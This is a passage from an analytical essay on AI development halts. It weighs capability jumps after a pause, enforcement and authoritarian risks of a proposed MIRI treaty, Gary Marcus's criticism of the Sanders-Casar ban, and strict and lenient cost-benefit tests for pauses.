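A halt can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a two-year halt, they could build a far more powerful model as soon as it is over. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same amount of compute would do the work of 36 times as much, before counting the new chips. Safety researchers would have had two years to prepare, but no models of intermediate strength to study.

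A halt could end gradually. A regulator could let the effective size of training runs double every three months, which would spread a 36-fold increase over about 16 months. The regulator would have to count efficiency gains as well as operations, which is difficult for the same reasons that compute thresholds go out of date. Controls on chips and research during the halt would also reduce the jump, but would make the halt more expensive and intrusive.

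### The powers needed to enforce it

A halt needs stronger enforcement than a reporting law does, because a company that cheats could gain an enormous advantage. Under the MIRI treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for chips, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. The treaty's sponsors would pressure countries outside it with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Trying to disrupt a nuclear-armed country's project could start a war.

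Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal creates some risk of authoritarian rule and could leak sensitive information, though they think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarianism. MIRI's earlier research agenda rates the risk of a bad permanent political order under a halt as medium, and the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low. These ratings are judgments, but the researchers deserve credit for acknowledging that a halt carries political danger.

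The worry is weaker for the limit of 16 H100s, which affects few private individuals, and for inspections, since inspectors can monitor a data center without monitoring anybody's opinions. Restrictions on research are more troubling because they limit what scientists may study and publish. A government that wanted to misuse the treaty could call almost any work in machine learning a step toward superintelligence. Independent courts, a published list of forbidden research and a requirement to renew the restrictions would help, but some member countries would have no independent courts.

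### Where Gary Marcus draws the line

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants strong regulation of AI but opposes the Sanders-Casar ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) is open to stopping development temporarily, possibly for several years, while people learn much more about regulation and alignment. He also wants an AI agency. He objects to a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI in one country, which he thinks would leave the United States behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people.

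The last complaint has some merit. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies already sell models that are better than most people at many tasks. A prosecutor might argue that some of those products qualify, and a company could reply that its model still fails at simple tasks. A definition this uncertain is a poor basis for a 20-year prison sentence. Stan describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat people in most domains, which is narrower but still hard to measure.

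Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. Under that wording, narrow tools and models well below the frontier could continue. Developers could build more general, autonomous and intelligent systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align and control those systems.

This wording doesn't necessarily shorten the halt. If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a very capable model, no company would pass for now. The conditional version is still better than an unconditional ban by the least-cost test. Both forbid the system while nobody can show that it is safe, but the unconditional ban would keep denying people the system's benefits even after someone could. The conditional version also rewards companies for safety research, since that is how they get permission.

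A defender of the ban could answer that officials make mistakes and that companies will press them to approve weak safety cases. A flat prohibition would better resist that pressure, but Congress could get most of this advantage by requiring its own vote as well as the authority's approval. Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban at any time, though supporters of development would need a majority in both houses and the president's signature, however good the evidence of safety had become.

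The end of the bill's temporary pause has little to do with safety. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the new department short of staff, or end it early by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules. A pause should end when somebody has fixed a stated danger, and it should have an expiry date in case nobody can agree.

### Passing a strict test and a lenient one

A strict cost-benefit test would require evidence that the extra time lowers the risk, by at least 0.72 points for a two-year halt at the costs assumed above. The halt also has to do better than cheaper measures. It costs about $30 trillion more than a three-month delay, so it has to remove about 0.63 points more risk. Its supporters would need to name the research they expect to finish in that time and explain why a shorter delay would not be enough.

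They would also need to keep the countervailing risks small. In practice the halt would have to:

- include China and be enforceable elsewhere, or end before the American lead runs out;
- exempt existing models and narrow tools that pose little danger;
- have an end condition that an independent body can apply, and lapse unless someone renews it;
- restart development in steps.

OpenAI's August pause comes closest to being proportionate. It was short, affected only some training, and responded to a particular failure. Liu reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, which is a substantial but bearable burden. But the pause lacked independent verification, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the new safeguards were good enough or even whether safety was the real reason for it. A law could let an agency order a similar stop after a serious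 incident, with a time limit and court review.

The off switch could also pass a strict test if governments limited it at first to locating large concentrations of chips, agreeing on inspection methods and preparing emergency plans. These steps would be far less burdensome than stopping development, and they would make any later halt shorter and easier to enforce. A full halt for decades is much harder to justify, because it would require a high initial risk, a large and credible reduction in that risk, and more international cooperation than has yet appeared.

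A lenient test would require only that the threat was genuine, that no less burdensome measure offered the same protection, and that the halt didn't make some other catastrophe more likely. It would not require the 0.72 points. Someone who applies maximin to the risk of extinction could support the MIRI treaty without estimating its benefits, if the treaty had a real chance of working and officials reviewed it regularly. A national pause of a few months could also pass if the government used the time to negotiate and secure its laboratories.

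The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill would fail even this test if other countries refused to join. Superintelligence built abroad could kill Americans as easily as one built in California, so the worst outcome would still be possible. The United States would also have given up the benefits of building superintelligence and much of its influence over how others build it.
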